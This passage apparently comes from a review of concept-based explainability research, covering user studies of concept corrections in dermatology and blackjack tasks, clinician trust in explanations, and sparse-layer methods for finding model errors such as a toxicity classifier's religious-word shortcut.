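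*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) also corrected only known mistakes in cancer images. This raised the AUC of the diagnosis by 0.139 for lung nodules but by only 0.011 for masses. The test assumes someone already knows which concepts are wrong, as the paper acknowledges, but a radiologist would have to find them first.

### When people make the corrections

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested this with users at Cardiff University. Twelve dermatology experts each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth, working with a model that scored 22 concepts and correctly diagnosed about 70% of the photographs. They could change any concept score with sliders, and the model immediately updated its diagnosis.

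Seven experts made 93 changes with the sliders, but only 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis. Those who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Twelve people are too few to detect a modest benefit.

In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with a model that recommended moves. Some had a model that was right about 99% of the time, and others had one that was right 81% of the time. The table shows how often players chose the best move, excluding the groups that also saw heatmaps.

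| What players had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Recommendation and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders as well, but never used them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders as well, and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concepts improved play, though the evidence is modest (one-sided *p* = 0.042). Using the sliders had no significant effect overall, but it may have helped with the less accurate model, which had more mistakes to correct. Only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders chose to use them, so the players in the last two rows may have differed in other ways.

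Many of the 243 changes in the blackjack experiment weren't corrections. The researchers classified 160 of them as adjustments, which include attempts to see how the model would react. These models ended in a small neural network, so no simple list of weights could show people which concepts mattered. A sparse linear layer might have made the sliders more useful, but the researchers didn't test one.

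People's changes to the concept scores usually made them more accurate or left them about as accurate, but mostly didn't improve the model's predictions. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and the model rely on different concepts. Leakage could have the same effect, because correcting a score may remove hidden information that the final layer was using.

People also miss many of the mistakes they could correct. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports that the odds of changing a concept were about five times higher when the model had detected the concepts wrongly. But its regression implies that a typical participant changed something in only about 12% of those cases, compared with 3% when the model had detected the concepts correctly. Excluding participants who never changed anything, the figures are about 35% and 10%.

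Corrections seem to work better when people know something the model doesn't. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier recommendation system whose recommendations improved by 20% to 47% when users edited the concepts in their own profiles. In another experiment, people removed misleading concepts from a whole model after the data had changed, which worked better than removing concepts at random and nearly as well as retraining.

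### Liking an explanation and trusting the model

The blackjack players also rated how well they understood the model's explanations, on a scale that Furby and colleagues rescaled to a maximum of 1. With the accurate model, players who saw concepts rated their understanding at 0.78 on average. Players who saw only the recommendation gave an average of 0.74, although they had no explanation to rate. Such ratings may therefore mostly reflect how people feel about the whole system.

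Most studies with clinicians also measure opinions like these. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, with 46 participants at six hospitals, clinicians judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred concepts to heatmap-style explanations. Only one of the studies the review describes in detail reports better performance. In that study, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with interactive concept explanations. Two studies of heatmap-style explanations for prostate scans had poor results, but they also differed from this one in other ways.

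Greater trust in a model is useful only if the model is accurate enough to justify it. Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people agreed with the model. Experts who didn't touch the sliders agreed with 81.8% of its diagnoses, although only 70% were right, which suggests they trusted it too much. When experts used the sliders, they agreed with only 65.6% of its original diagnoses. The sliders may not have caused the lower agreement, since people probably use them when they already have doubts. In the blackjack experiment, players agreed with the model more often when they used the sliders (86.7%) than when they didn't (77.1%).

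*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. Explanations could raise trust if they were clear, concise and clinically relevant, but could lower it if they were confusing or demanding. In the Clarity experiment, trust rose with concept precision, but the more trusted models weren't necessarily more accurate.

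### Finding the cause of an error

Short explanations have worked better when people look for the cause of a known error. Wong and colleagues could correct 26% of their sparse ImageNet model's mistakes by setting a single feature to zero. They showed people 1,330 of the photographs behind these mistakes, each with pictures of two features, but did not show the correct or predicted class. People said that the feature behind the mistake matched the photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature, so they could often see what had misled the model. But all the photographs were known mistakes, so nobody had to decide whether the model was wrong.

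The researchers also used sparse layers to look for faults in models that detect toxic comments. In one model, 27% of the words linked to its main features for toxicity referred to nationalities, religions or sexual identities. In the dense version, the figure was only 7.5%, even across the ten features with the largest weights.

Another model had received extra training to remove this bias. Its sparse layer showed that it had instead learned to treat words such as "christianity" as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments made the sparse version classify 74.4% of them as harmless and the dense version 62.2%, so the original model had the fault too. However, the researchers read the short lists themselves and had no comparison group that searched for the same fault without the lists.
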